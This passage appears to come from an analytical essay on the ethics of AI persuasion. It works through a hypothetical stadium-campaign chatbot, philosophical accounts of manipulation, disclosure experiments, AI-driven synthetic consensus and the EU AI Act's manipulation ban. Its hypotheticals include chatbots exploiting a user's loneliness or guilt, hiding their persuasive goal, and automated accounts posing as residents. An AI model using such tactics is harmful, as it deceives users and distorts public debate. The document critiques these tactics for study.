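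Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, distinguishes considerations that cancel an objection from those that merely outweigh it. The difference affects what a persuader owes people afterwards. An outweighed objection leaves a "moral remainder", and the persuader may owe the other person an apology. The company would owe residents nothing if they had validly consented to the guilt appeal, but if its only justification was a good enough purpose, they could still reasonably resent what it did.

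Shlomo Cohen denies that there is any presumption against manipulation. He thinks it seems bad because people think of the most extreme examples. People constantly use non-rational influence to calm one another's insecurities and get past awkward moments, and Cohen considers this too important to human cooperation for manipulation to be inherently bad. One reply is that people who call something manipulation usually mean to criticise it, and that anyone who defines it neutrally must still explain why the bad cases are bad. Cohen's examples also differ greatly from the stadium campaign. A host who flatters a nervous guest wants the guest to enjoy the evening, and the guest could do the same for the host. The company wants Elena's vote, and she has no similar way to influence the company.

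### What makes manipulation wrong

Harm is the most obvious reason manipulation is wrong, but it can't be the only one, because manipulating people for their own good often seems wrong even when it works. Few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Harm surely makes it worse, though, as when manipulators draw people into bad contracts or abusive relationships.

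Another answer is that manipulation undermines *autonomy*, a person's ability to govern their own life. A difficult case for this view is a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation seems to support her autonomy, yet it would have been better to help her honestly. Defenders of the view can say that the friend interfered with her autonomy at the time but protected it over the following years, which explains why the manipulation was both regrettable and justified.

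Sarah Buss argues that autonomy has relatively little to do with what makes manipulation wrong. She points out that manipulators normally leave people able to choose, and rely on them to do so. Elena still decides how to vote after reading the guilt appeal. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since some of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is courtship, with its feigned indifference and carefully chosen music. In her view, a seducer goes wrong when he treats the other person as "a character in his plot" instead of as an equal.

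Defenders of the autonomy account reply that autonomy may require more than making a choice. Someone who is under heavy pressure, or has false beliefs about how to get what she wants, still makes choices but is less able to pursue her own ends. This is a good answer to the point about Elena's vote. They can also say that manipulation in courtship isn't wrong if an autonomous person would welcome it. That is less convincing unless they have an independent way to tell what an autonomous person would welcome. The simplest way is to ask people beforehand, which is one reason consent matters so much.

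A third account, which draws on Kant, holds that manipulators treat people as devices to operate. Claudia Mills writes that they see reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can serve as well as a good one. Taken too strictly, this account would rule out all emotional appeals, since Kant's idea of a rational agent leaves little room for feeling. Renzo avoids this problem by arguing that manipulators exploit people's own ability to act for reasons and make it serve the manipulators' ends. He thinks this applies to well-meant manipulation too. The woman's friend wants her to achieve her own goal, but imposes that end on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Renzo's account fits the stadium software well, because the software works by getting residents to think about the vote, and nothing about their thinking matters to its success except the answer they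 reach.

Sophie Gibert rejects all these accounts. She holds that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right, specifically a right against interference. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) describes her examples. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that the ties seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and the opponent starts taking bad shots. A negotiator plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender. All three make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them wrongs anyone.

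Parmer replies that the ethics of selling and negotiating is in dispute, so these examples can't settle much. Where such tactics are permissible, he thinks the conventions of a competition can explain why, since the players share the benefits of competing. He adds that the police would also owe the hostage taker no apology for locking him up, but locking people up is still wrong by default. Parmer also challenges Gibert on a case in which Molly wants to date Tom, who isn't tall. She truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have.

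Gibert's view is still useful because an assessor who applies it has to name the right that a company infringed. The message that the software chose because Elena seemed lonely might infringe a right to privacy. The guilt appeal contains no lie and uses no private information, so it is harder to name a right that it infringes, and anyone who thinks it wrongs her has a reason to prefer one of the other accounts. Parmer's point about conventions also counts against the company, because Elena never agreed to play a game against it.

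The choice of account determines how much an excuse can achieve.

| What makes manipulation wrong | If the target gave informed consent | If the target benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Any harm remains, though the target accepted the risk | Nothing is wrong |
| Loss of autonomy | Usually nothing is wrong | Still wrong, unless only autonomy over a whole life counts |
| Treating people as devices | Nothing is wrong if the target adopted the plan as their own | Still wrong |
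| Infringing another right | Nothing is wrong if the target can waive that right | Still an infringement, though perhaps a justified one |

### Whether accurate argument can wrong someone

Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful rational persuasion online* that a company can still need an excuse for persuading people when it uses only true and relevant reasons. A persuader meets their four conditions for rational persuasion if they deliberately change someone's attitude only by giving reasons, and the person adopts the new attitude because of at least some of those reasons. A reason must be a fact that supports the attitude, so telling someone that a glass of poison is water gives them no reason to drink it. Threats and bribes don't count as reasons either.

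Persuasion can meet all four conditions and still have a feature that makes other kinds of influence wrong. It may interfere with autonomy, induce a mistake, treat someone as less than an equal, cause harm, or come from a person who lacks the *standing* to offer it, meaning that it isn't their place. Mitchell and Douglas describe three ways this can happen:

- A politician talks about jobs to conservative workers and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group. He never mentions to either audience the policies that would lose him its votes.
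- Bertha has just learned that she is pregnant and wants time to think. An acquaintance immediately presses her with good reasons for one choice.
- Daphne knows that a shop is unexpectedly closed. She tells Charles its usual hours and other true facts so that he will believe it is open.

They think the internet makes all three easier, because persuaders can reach huge numbers of people quickly and choose precisely whom to reach. A platform could infer from Bertha's browsing that she is considering an abortion and show her a stranger's arguments that evening. A chatbot could intrude in the same way if she asked only for a clinic's opening hours and it volunteered reasons against going. The effects of targeting may still be modest. Mitchell and Douglas cite a study of the 2018 Texas elections in which digital advertisements had almost no effect overall, though those about abortion raised turnout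 among women in competitive districts by 1.86 percentage points.

One reply is that giving reasons is innocent and the wrong comes from something else. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, blames the setting, which suggests changing platforms before asking speakers to hold back. Mills defends the politician by arguing that nobody can cover every policy in one speech. Mitchell and Douglas answer that the politician chooses topics to win votes, not because they matter most to the audience. They also claim only that persuading someone with a rational argument can still be wrong, not that the argument's rationality makes it wrong. This seems right, and it doesn't condemn every accurate argument. If Elena asks about the stadium and the chatbot openly tells her about both the rent and the queues, none of the three faults is present.

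A good argument can also be hard to resist, and this alone shouldn't count against it. Many philosophers think we have a reason not to use any influence that people can't easily resist. *Rational Persuasion, Effort and 'Easy Resistibility' (2025)* argues that if "easily" means "with little effort", people can't easily resist even the clearest cases of rational persuasion.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, goes further and argues that sincere people can manipulate others with true and relevant reasons. In Breakey's example, Anna wants Bob to share her pro-choice view of abortion. Unlike Daphne, she believes her own conclusion, and she thinks it is well supported. She knows some accurate facts about fetal development that Bob would consider important evidence against it, but she deliberately leaves them out because she thinks they would mislead him. Bob has no compelling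 reason to expect this. Breakey says her strategy fails a "sunlight test" because it wouldn't work if Bob understood it.

Anna could reply that she is leading Bob towards the truth and that nobody can mention everything. Breakey partly agrees. Someone with little time may concentrate on the strongest points, and there is no such manipulation when the listener should expect a one-sided case, as customers do from a salesperson. But lack of time is a poor excuse in a long conversation, and a chatbot can continue for as long as the user likes. Its apparent role also matters. A chatbot called "Vote Yes" may leave the opposing case to its opponents, while one called "Stadium Information" should include the queues even if the company sincerely considers them unimportant.

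Marshall's claim is the broadest, because it covers ordinary political persuasion between people of good will. Marshall assumes that people keep many political beliefs for personal reasons, such as belonging to a community, and that they regard those beliefs as proof of their good judgement. Suppose Elena opposes the stadium partly because her new friends do. A persuader who ignores this is insensitive to what she could lose, one who says "You only think that because of your friends" is uncivil, and one who quietly works around her attachment is manipulating her.

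Marshall applies this to canvassers whom David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied. The canvassers listened to voters without judging, exchanged personal stories with them, and reduced their prejudice against transgender people and undocumented immigrants for months. Marshall thinks the results may well justify the method. But the canvassers seemed open-minded when they weren't, and they didn't disclose that they were trained in a psychological technique.

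Others think that respect requires persuasion. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson hold that mutual respect calls for constructive engagement with people who disagree, and Neil Levy considers giving people arguments and evidence to be as respectful as possible. Refusing to argue with Elena because her beliefs matter to her could itself be condescending. Marshall agrees that persuasion can express respect and claims only a presumption against it, which other considerations sometimes cancel or outweigh. Since that presumption applies to nearly every campaigner, it can't distinguish good chatbots from bad ones. But it gives an assessor a reason to check whether a chatbot imitates open-mindedness, which software can easily do with everyone at once.

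### The user asked for it

Suppose Maya's brother decides to quit smoking, installs an AI coach and tells it to do whatever it takes. The coach may nag him in ways that would be objectionable from a stranger, because he has adopted its goal. Marshall thinks that fully informed, rational consent can remove the objection even to underhanded rhetorical tricks.

Agreeing to "whatever it takes" is not fully informed consent, however. Marshall imagines a cousin who plans to drive to a white supremacist convention and invites you to try to stop him. Even with that invitation, it isn't clear that you may hide his keys. Psychotherapy is a better model, since patients typically give informed consent to the techniques. The coach should therefore ask Maya's brother which tactics it may use and what information it may draw on. He might accept nightly nagging and reminders about his daughter's asthma but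 refuse messages to his boss. He has also agreed only to help to quit smoking, so his consent doesn't cover being steered towards a sponsor's nicotine gum.

Consent is hardest to judge when a smoker who asked an AI coach to help him quit wants a cigarette at eleven at night and tells the coach to leave him alone. He may be withdrawing his consent, or he may be giving in to the temptation he asked the coach to help him resist. It is best to let him decide in advance how the coach should respond, for example that "stop" ends all pressure at once but allows one plain reminder the next morning. An assessor should be suspicious if the company made that choice for him, especially if it earns more when he keeps talking.

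The stadium company has a much weaker case. Elena asked for information when she opened the chat, and perhaps accepted that the company would argue for its own project, but she didn't ask anyone to find out what makes her feel guilty.

### The user knew it was an AI

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to have little effect on how much it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Support for the policies rose 9.74 points on average. With the AI label, it rose 1.04 points less than with the human label and 0.11 points more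 than with no label, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The policies weren't widely discussed and the messages relied on evidence, so a label might matter more for a personal story.

Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models (2024)*, a research survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But people can think less of a message and still be persuaded by it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content (2025)* found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence (2026)* tested warnings about a chatbot that tends to flatter and agree with its users. The warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but had limited effect on whether people accepted its advice.

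In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with the same persuasive chatbot, and only the information on the screen differed.

| What participants saw | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
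| The AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including its position, its method and an order to hide its goal | 6.3 points |

The AI label gave participants almost no new information, since at least 98 percent of every group realised they had talked to an AI. It might be more informative on a social network, where people can mistake thirty automated accounts for neighbours.

### Disclosing the speaker, the goal and the method

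The company could truthfully label its chatbot as an AI and still hide everything else that matters to Elena.

| Disclosure | What the chatbot might say | What Elena still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | "I'm an AI system, and the property company runs me." | Whether it is informing her or trying to change her vote |
| Goal | "I'm trying to persuade you to vote yes." | How it decides what to say to her |
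| Method | "I chose this message because you seem lonely." | Who wants her to read it, and why |

Knowing who is speaking helps a listener judge the speaker's interests and expertise. If she knows the goal, she can look for the other side's case, and if she knows the method, she can ask whether a message moved her for a good reason. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fuller disclosure combined the goal and the method, so we can't tell which of the two reduced the effect. But they presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so people could already guess the goal. This suggests that learning about the method, or about the order to conceal the goal, may have mattered a good deal.

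Disclosing a commercial interest had a smaller effect in the experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". With ordinary search, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent when a chatbot promoted those books. When participants also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, the chatbot's figure was 55.5 percent. That drop could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a reduction of about 12 points. The labels identified the products being promoted but not the techniques the chatbot used. People may also care less about which novel they get than about public policy.

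The drop in persuasion is only a partial measure of how well a disclosure works. If Elena knows who is arguing, for what and how, and the rent figure still convinces her, the disclosure has succeeded. Some of the people who resisted Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot may have rejected sound arguments because they distrusted the campaign. Open campaigns can also still persuade people. The chatbot kept half its effect when disclosed, and in Kalla's experiment one open conversation moved people far more than eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

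Disclosing an attempt to influence people removes the wrong of concealment, but not any other wrongs. Telling people "We are about to make you feel guilty" doesn't make the guilt any less excessive. A disclosure can also be false, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want rules that make disclosures binding and let outsiders audit them.

### The user benefits

Suppose an employer gives its staff a wellness chatbot and secretly has it frighten smokers into quitting. Those who quit will probably live longer. If harm were all that mattered, the employer would have done nothing wrong, but the staff could reasonably object that it should have asked them. Many smokers would like help to stop, so the employer could have offered them the coach that Maya's brother chose. If manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, having this honest alternative greatly weakens the employer's excuse.

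The woman tempted to return to an abusive partner is a better candidate. The danger is serious and close, she has already decided to leave, and her friend may not have time for anything better than making her feel guilty about a promise to her sister. The friend is helping her carry out her own decision, while the employer is acting on its own view of how other people should live.

Persuasion can affect customers' satisfaction, so satisfaction is weaker proof of a benefit than companies may claim. Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their book for one dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each group the chatbot had tried to persuade, which means roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it gave it up.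 Most stood by their choice, which is some evidence that the chatbot hadn't harmed them but only weak evidence that it had helped. Chatbot users enjoyed the experience more than people who used ordinary search, but they weren't more confident that the book suited them.

Even when a benefit justifies manipulation, the moral remainder persists. The friend should later tell the woman what he did, so that she can object and decide how far to trust him in future. The employer would have to tell every smoker on its staff. If it is unwilling, it probably doubts they would agree that they had been better off without a choice.

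## Judging the effect on public debate

If the property company dropped the guilt appeal, told residents who runs the chatbot and why, and used only accurate arguments that it believes, Elena would have little to complain about. But if the company wrote most of what residents read about the stadium, the town might still decide badly, even though no resident could point to a wrong that explains the bad decision.

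### Small effects on many people

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) distinguish a system's effects on individuals from its effects on how power, knowledge and resources are distributed in a society. They think critics of targeted advertising focus too much on individuals. An online advertisement seldom changes anyone's mind, and when it does, the person usually just buys one product instead of another. Even a changed vote makes almost no difference to the voter's life, since one vote hardly ever decides an election.

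Benn and Lazar use the term *stochastic manipulation* for influence that is unlikely to move any one person but can still shift a group. They argue that it doesn't gravely wrong the individuals. Suppose a trick works on one person in a hundred. If that person had as serious a complaint as the victim of a trick that was sure to work, and if failed attempts are nearly as bad as successful ones, then the other ninety-nine would have nearly as serious a complaint too, which seems absurd. Benn and Lazar conclude that manipulators show less disrespect when they are unlikely to succeed.

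This argument is doubtful for a whole campaign. A company that tries the trick on 8,000 voters can be practically certain that it will work on some of them, and each voter's odds of being tricked are low because the trick is weak, not because the company respects her. But Benn and Lazar's main objection, that a few people gain power over a whole population, holds however serious each voter's complaint is.

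Suspicion can also damage debate, even where the manipulation fails. Benn and Lazar compare it to fearing that some of your fellow citizens are human-looking robots that a central controller can reprogram. It is hard to argue in good faith with people who may be immune to argument. Benn and Lazar were writing about people swayed by targeted content, but in a town whose online groups contain thirty automated accounts, the fear is literally true. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) notes that people become more critical of arguments when they know or suspect that an AI is involved. This is healthy if an AI is involved, but it also means that a real neighbour mistaken for one gets a less fair hearing.

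### Who supplies the arguments

In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) discusses four reasons to worry even when sponsors use AI to produce genuine arguments for conclusions they want people to accept.

McKenna mostly rejects the concern that it might be irrational to change your mind because of a machine's argument. A good argument about tax is good whoever produced it. People often have to trust the source of a figure, but human sources lie and make mistakes too. A very well-informed friend would be a better guide, but few people have one for every topic.

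Another worry draws on John Stuart Mill's view that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. If models did all the summarising and arguing, people might hold the same conclusions but no longer be able to defend them. McKenna finds this worry hard to dismiss, but also finds it hard to explain, step by step, why people would stop arguing just because a machine can do it for them.

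In his main argument, McKenna compares models to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for a living and whose name came to stand for clever but misleading reasoning. A model will likewise argue either side on request, such as for or against eating meat, and has no stake in either. That isn't necessarily bad, since people with a stake have a motive to lie. But models could damage the "marketplace of arguments", McKenna's term for the stock of arguments that people use to discuss moral and political questions. Nobody can think of every consideration alone, so everyone depends on that stock to represent the good arguments on each side. AI removes the labour that used to limit how many arguments one party could circulate, and only a few companies can build the most capable systems. Those companies could therefore determine which arguments people come across, even if they meant well.

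The stadium example shows how this could happen without anyone lying. Suppose twenty arguments for the stadium and twenty against are circulating in the town, and each resident comes across ten of them at random. Nearly everyone sees both sides. If the company then has a model write 400 more arguments in favour, all accurate, over 60 percent of residents will see no arguments against the stadium among their ten. Many of the 400 would repeat one another, but those residents would still not see the other side.

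McKenna contrasts his worry with that of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who fears "hypersuasion", an exceptional persuasive power that comes from cheaply and relentlessly fitting content to each person. McKenna considers this alarmist. The studies available to him found that models were about as persuasive as people, and he thinks evolution has made humans alert to signs that someone is untrustworthy. Newer evidence supports Floridi on this point. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 were more persuasive than champion debaters. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the various groups of human persuaders.

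In the same experiments, the models' advantage depended on how much they could write. This also supports McKenna, who worries more about the quantity of AI argument than its quality. The disagreement matters less for remedies, because one that Floridi proposes, fair competition among those who use the technology, would also address McKenna's worry.

Hackenburg and colleagues write that power could become concentrated among those who can afford the most capable systems, or among the companies that build them. If the stadium's supporters and opponents used the same model, its developer could still tilt the debate by deciding which positions the model will produce arguments for. McKenna's point about high costs applies mainly to developers, since a campaigner can rent a model or download one such as Llama. An assessor therefore needs to count the independent developers supplying the campaigns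 as well as the campaigns themselves.

McKenna's remaining argument, a political one, is that any rule about acceptable AI persuasion will probably refer to truth, balance or good intentions, and people will disagree about whether a campaign has met it. Someone who distrusts a vaccine will think that a health office's chatbot breaks the rule, and people will then argue about the rule as well as the vaccine. That is a good reason to look for standards about how people argue instead of which conclusions are right.

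### The better argument

Habermas's ideal, that only the better argument should have any force, is a standard of this kind. It requires speakers to mean what they say, give reasons when challenged, concede good objections, and let everyone affected take part. Habermas contrasts *communicative* action, in which people try to reach an understanding, with *strategic* action, in which they try to get a result. A salesman who will say whatever closes the sale is acting strategically, even if he is polite. Crosato (2024), in *Discourse Ethics to the Test of ICTs*, thinks that contemporary technologies have broadened communication far beyond this division.

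Meeting the ideal also depends on how the discussion is moderated. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) includes organising the debate, giving proposals equal consideration and looking for justifications in its full sense of moderation. A moderator who only removed abusive posts would let through all 400 of the company's arguments and do nothing to help the twenty on the other side get equal consideration.

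Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, use Habermas's theory to study how language models persuade. They took 13,504 posts on social and political topics from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their opinions and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The posts date from before 2016, so no language model wrote them. Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 each replied to every post. Other software estimated which of nine social purposes each text served, such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust or pointing out similarities.

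Human replies that won a delta were more likely than other human replies to convey knowledge (by 84 percent) and similarity (by 58 percent). The models conveyed knowledge 47 percent less and similarity 39 percent less than the winning humans did, but nearly all their replies expressed trust, often with an opening like the one in the paper's title. GPT-3.5 also tended to mirror the poster, for instance by answering support with support. In a separate test, crowdworkers compared 100 of its replies with human replies that had won a delta, and judged GPT-3.5's more likely to change the poster's mind in 83 percent of cases.

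The crowdworkers were guessing about someone else's mind, and all three models are old. The method also has a theoretical problem, because the software detects phrases that express trust or support, while Habermas's standard depends on whether the speaker is really trying to reach an understanding. If a model's replies to almost everyone include a phrase like "I understand", the phrase is no evidence that the model understands them. The results may therefore describe strategic action that sounds like communicative action.

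Hackenburg and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the better argument isn't always more persuasive. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If listeners can't tell which claims are accurate, a debate between persuasive AI systems won't reliably favour the side with the better case.

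*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) proposes a different role for AI models. They would raise doubts, rebut arguments, suggest alternatives and consistently give evidence for their claims, without trying to persuade people of a decision. If Elena leaned towards no, such a chatbot would give her the best case for yes, and then the best case for no if she changed her mind. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also argues that AI should support deliberation, but acknowledges that the evidence so far comes from carefully designed settings and doesn't show that such tools work reliably elsewhere.

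### Reasons the persuader doesn't accept

The political scientist Keith Dowding, in *Power and persuasion* (2015), proposes two conditions for persuasion that is neither coercive nor manipulative. Persuaders must use reasons they hold themselves, and they must intend to seek the truth with the listener, which includes being willing to change their own minds. A minister who thinks a crime figure is worthless, but quotes it because it frightens voters, fails the first condition. Dowding admits that perhaps no real deliberation fully meets these conditions, and treats them as a way to judge how manipulative a deliberation is.

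The condition on reasons may be too strict even for people. Gregory Whitfield objects that it rules out arguing from premises that only the listener accepts. For example, a manager who hates football can honestly tell a fan that the stadium would let him watch the local team every Saturday. A looser condition would require only that the manager think this is a good reason for someone who likes football. Democratic politics needs some allowance like this because people often support the same policy for different reasons.

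It is unclear whose reasons should count when a machine persuades someone. Dowding's conditions may rule out all AI persuasion if they require the model itself to hold the reasons it gives, since a model may hold no reasons at all and will usually argue the opposite case on request. An assessor can still apply the conditions to the people behind the system, the model's other answers and how the system handles a listener's objections.

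| Where to look | What to check | How the stadium campaign could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor | Whether it relies on the same reasons in its own decisions | The chatbot promises more trade for local shops, but the company's own forecast expects none |
| The model | Whether it makes the same claim when nobody has told it to persuade | It calls the evidence on shops strong in the campaign and mixed in a neutral conversation |
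| The exchange | Whether a good objection can change anything | The chatbot argues for yes whatever residents tell it, and nobody reads their replies |

Most campaigns would struggle with the last of these. A human canvasser can rarely change a policy either, but she can report what she heard or stop campaigning if she loses the argument. The company could come closer to Dowding's standard by sending residents' objections to its planners and publishing what they changed as a result.

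### Accounts that pose as a public

Automated accounts can also give a false impression of how many people hold a view. Suppose 100 residents regularly post about the stadium, 60 against it and 40 in favour. The agency's 30 accounts make it look as if supporters are ahead by 70 to 60. If 20 opponents then stop posting because they think they have lost, the apparent lead grows to 70 to 40. Even if the platform later deletes the 30 accounts, the remaining posters are split 40 to 40, which still misrepresents the town. This can happen even if every automated post contains a sound argument, because residents and councillors also pay attention to how many people seem to agree.

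Schroeder and colleagues call this effect "synthetic consensus" and think swarms of AI agents could produce it much more convincingly than older botnets. They warn that swarms could make rival groups seem to agree or keep them apart. Swarms could also harass politicians, academics and whistleblowers with abuse that looks spontaneous. They could fill the web with invented discussion that later becomes training data for other models. Some operators might be glad to be caught, since people would then doubt genuine posts. Daniel Thilo Schroeder is also the first author of *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, the October 2026 warning about Africa, so the two papers aren't independent assessments.

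There is little evidence yet that swarms change real people's opinions. The study by He and colleagues tested coordinated agents only on other language models, and the Russian accounts of 2016, which had no detectable effect, were far less adaptable than a swarm would be. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms' identity checks may keep AI persuaders from reaching their targets, and that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness.

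Sociologists have doubted the direct power of the media since the work of Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s. Badouard (2026) explains in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* that they found people are influenced mostly by those around them, and that "opinion leaders" within each group pass on and discuss what the media report. This finding is reassuring about broadcast propaganda, but much less so about accounts that pose as neighbours. An assessor can object to these accounts as deceptive without knowing how well they work. But claiming that they changed the result of a vote requires evidence of who saw the posts and how those people would otherwise have voted.

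### Influence that nobody intended

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants' posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. GPT-3 is long out of date and the slant was deliberate, but the experiment showed that a tool can influence the person it is helping without openly arguing with them.

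Later research has looked at models that had no instructions to persuade. In a 2024 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, cited by Dönmez and Falenska, likely voters changed their opinions after talking with such a model. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that some of these conversations concern politics and can shift people's views. According to Badouard, experiments suggest that this influence comes mainly from how chatbots select and present information. Their answers depend on the wording of the question, the company's filters, the model's training and what the user has said before. He wonders how many French people, on the morning of the presidential election's first round on 18 April 2027, will ask a chatbot that has detailed information about them how they should vote.

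Recommendation systems can also do harm that nobody planned. Benn and Lazar point out that developers design these systems to keep people's attention, and manipulative content is very good at holding the attention of the people it manipulates. The systems therefore lead users to human manipulators, although the developers may have wanted only to keep users on the site.

An accidental slant probably has little effect on each user, since eight weeks of deliberate hidden persuasion achieved little in Kalla's study. But a popular assistant can lean the same way with all its users, whereas the biases of a million human friends differ and partly cancel out. An assessor can look for a slant by asking the assistant the same political question in several neutral wordings and recording which facts and options it leaves out. A consistent slant is no longer accidental if the developer learns of it and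 does nothing.

### The case for leaving AI persuasion alone

Parties, churches and newspapers have always tried to persuade large numbers of people, and much of what they say is selective or misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think AI persuasion should be compared with the persuasion it replaces. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A town that replaced misleading leaflets with an accurate chatbot might have better public debate, even if the chatbot was more persuasive.

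People also resist persuasion. McKenna cites the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that humans are much less gullible than critics of propaganda suppose. Knowledge seems to help only a little. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But people's failure to notice false claims is a reason not to rely on their vigilance.

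Cheap AI could help people who have had the least say. Residents who oppose the stadium may have no budget, but a model can summarise the planning documents for them and help them write their case. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that small charities and grassroots campaigners could benefit this way, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* adds that AI may reveal agreement hidden by partisan framing. The benefit could disappear, though, if the company responds by producing ten times as much material, since residents have limited time to read.

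Restrictions could make matters worse. A ban on AI persuasion would favor established parties and newspapers, which already have staff and an audience. Benn and Lazar see a similar problem with asking platforms to promote reliable information, because this would give more power to a few unaccountable companies. They think giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even worse, since governments already have great power over their citizens.

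These objections are strongest against rules about which arguments may circulate. They are much weaker against a ban on fake residents, because the company could still publish all 400 of its arguments under its own name. Such a ban would not solve McKenna's problem of one side crowding out the other. The council could reduce that problem without silencing anyone by sending every voter a booklet that gives equal space to the cases for and against the stadium.

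## Checking the case against law and developers' rules

Written rules determine whether the property company has broken a law and whether its language model's developer could cut off the company's access. These rules often differ from the philosophical tests, so a message can be unethical without breaking them. Suppose the stadium town is in the European Union, where the main law is the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists nine banned practices. The first two are harmful manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), and harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, in Article 5(1)(b).

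### The ban on manipulation, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, so it could cover both the agency and the developer. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the Commission reads the article, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. A system breaks the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

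1. It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

*Subliminal* techniques work outside conscious awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. *Purposefully manipulative* techniques are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. The Commission's examples include background sounds that make people anxious and messages tailored to someone's personal data. *Deceptive* techniques present false or misleading information. The guilt appeal could qualify as manipulative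 even though Elena can see how it works, because the Commission includes influence that people notice but can't control or resist.

The word "purposefully" is misleading, since no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, explains that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because they earn good ratings. That describes the stadium software fairly well, which came to favour the guilt appeal by counting how many people said yes. Incidental manipulation doesn't count as purposeful if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

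The Commission also accepts that facts a model invents by accident may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if nobody uses the system in a sensitive context such as health or elections. The agency was trying to influence a vote, so it would have trouble relying on this exception for the Danish stadium.

The second and third conditions require an effect on what people do. Interfering with how Elena forms her opinions matters only if it is likely to change a decision. The authorities don't have to prove that it already has, and experiments like those on Gemini could help them judge what is likely. They would normally consider an average member of the targeted group, but with highly personalised messages they may consider a particular person instead, which suits a chatbot that writes something different to every resident. The Commission also borrows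 the consumer-law principle that accurate information can mislead people if a company presents it in a distorting way. The chatbot's account of the six favourable studies could therefore meet these conditions, although every sentence in it is true.

Most of the stadium messages would probably escape the ban because they don't meet its last condition, significant harm. The Commission mainly has in mind physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To decide whether harm is significant, it considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Serious injuries count as significant, but bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't. Wider harm to society can add to the case, but the Commission wants the bans read narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

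A yes vote doesn't injure Elena or cost her much money. But suppose the chatbot had hidden a clause making every household liable for €5,000 if the football club went bankrupt. That loss might well be significant, but there must also be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. If the chatbot changed 84 votes and the stadium was approved by a margin of 600, residents would have faced the same liability without the chatbot. An authority that stepped in before the vote couldn't have known the margin, so it might reach a different conclusion.

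The Commission's own examples show how much depends on the details.

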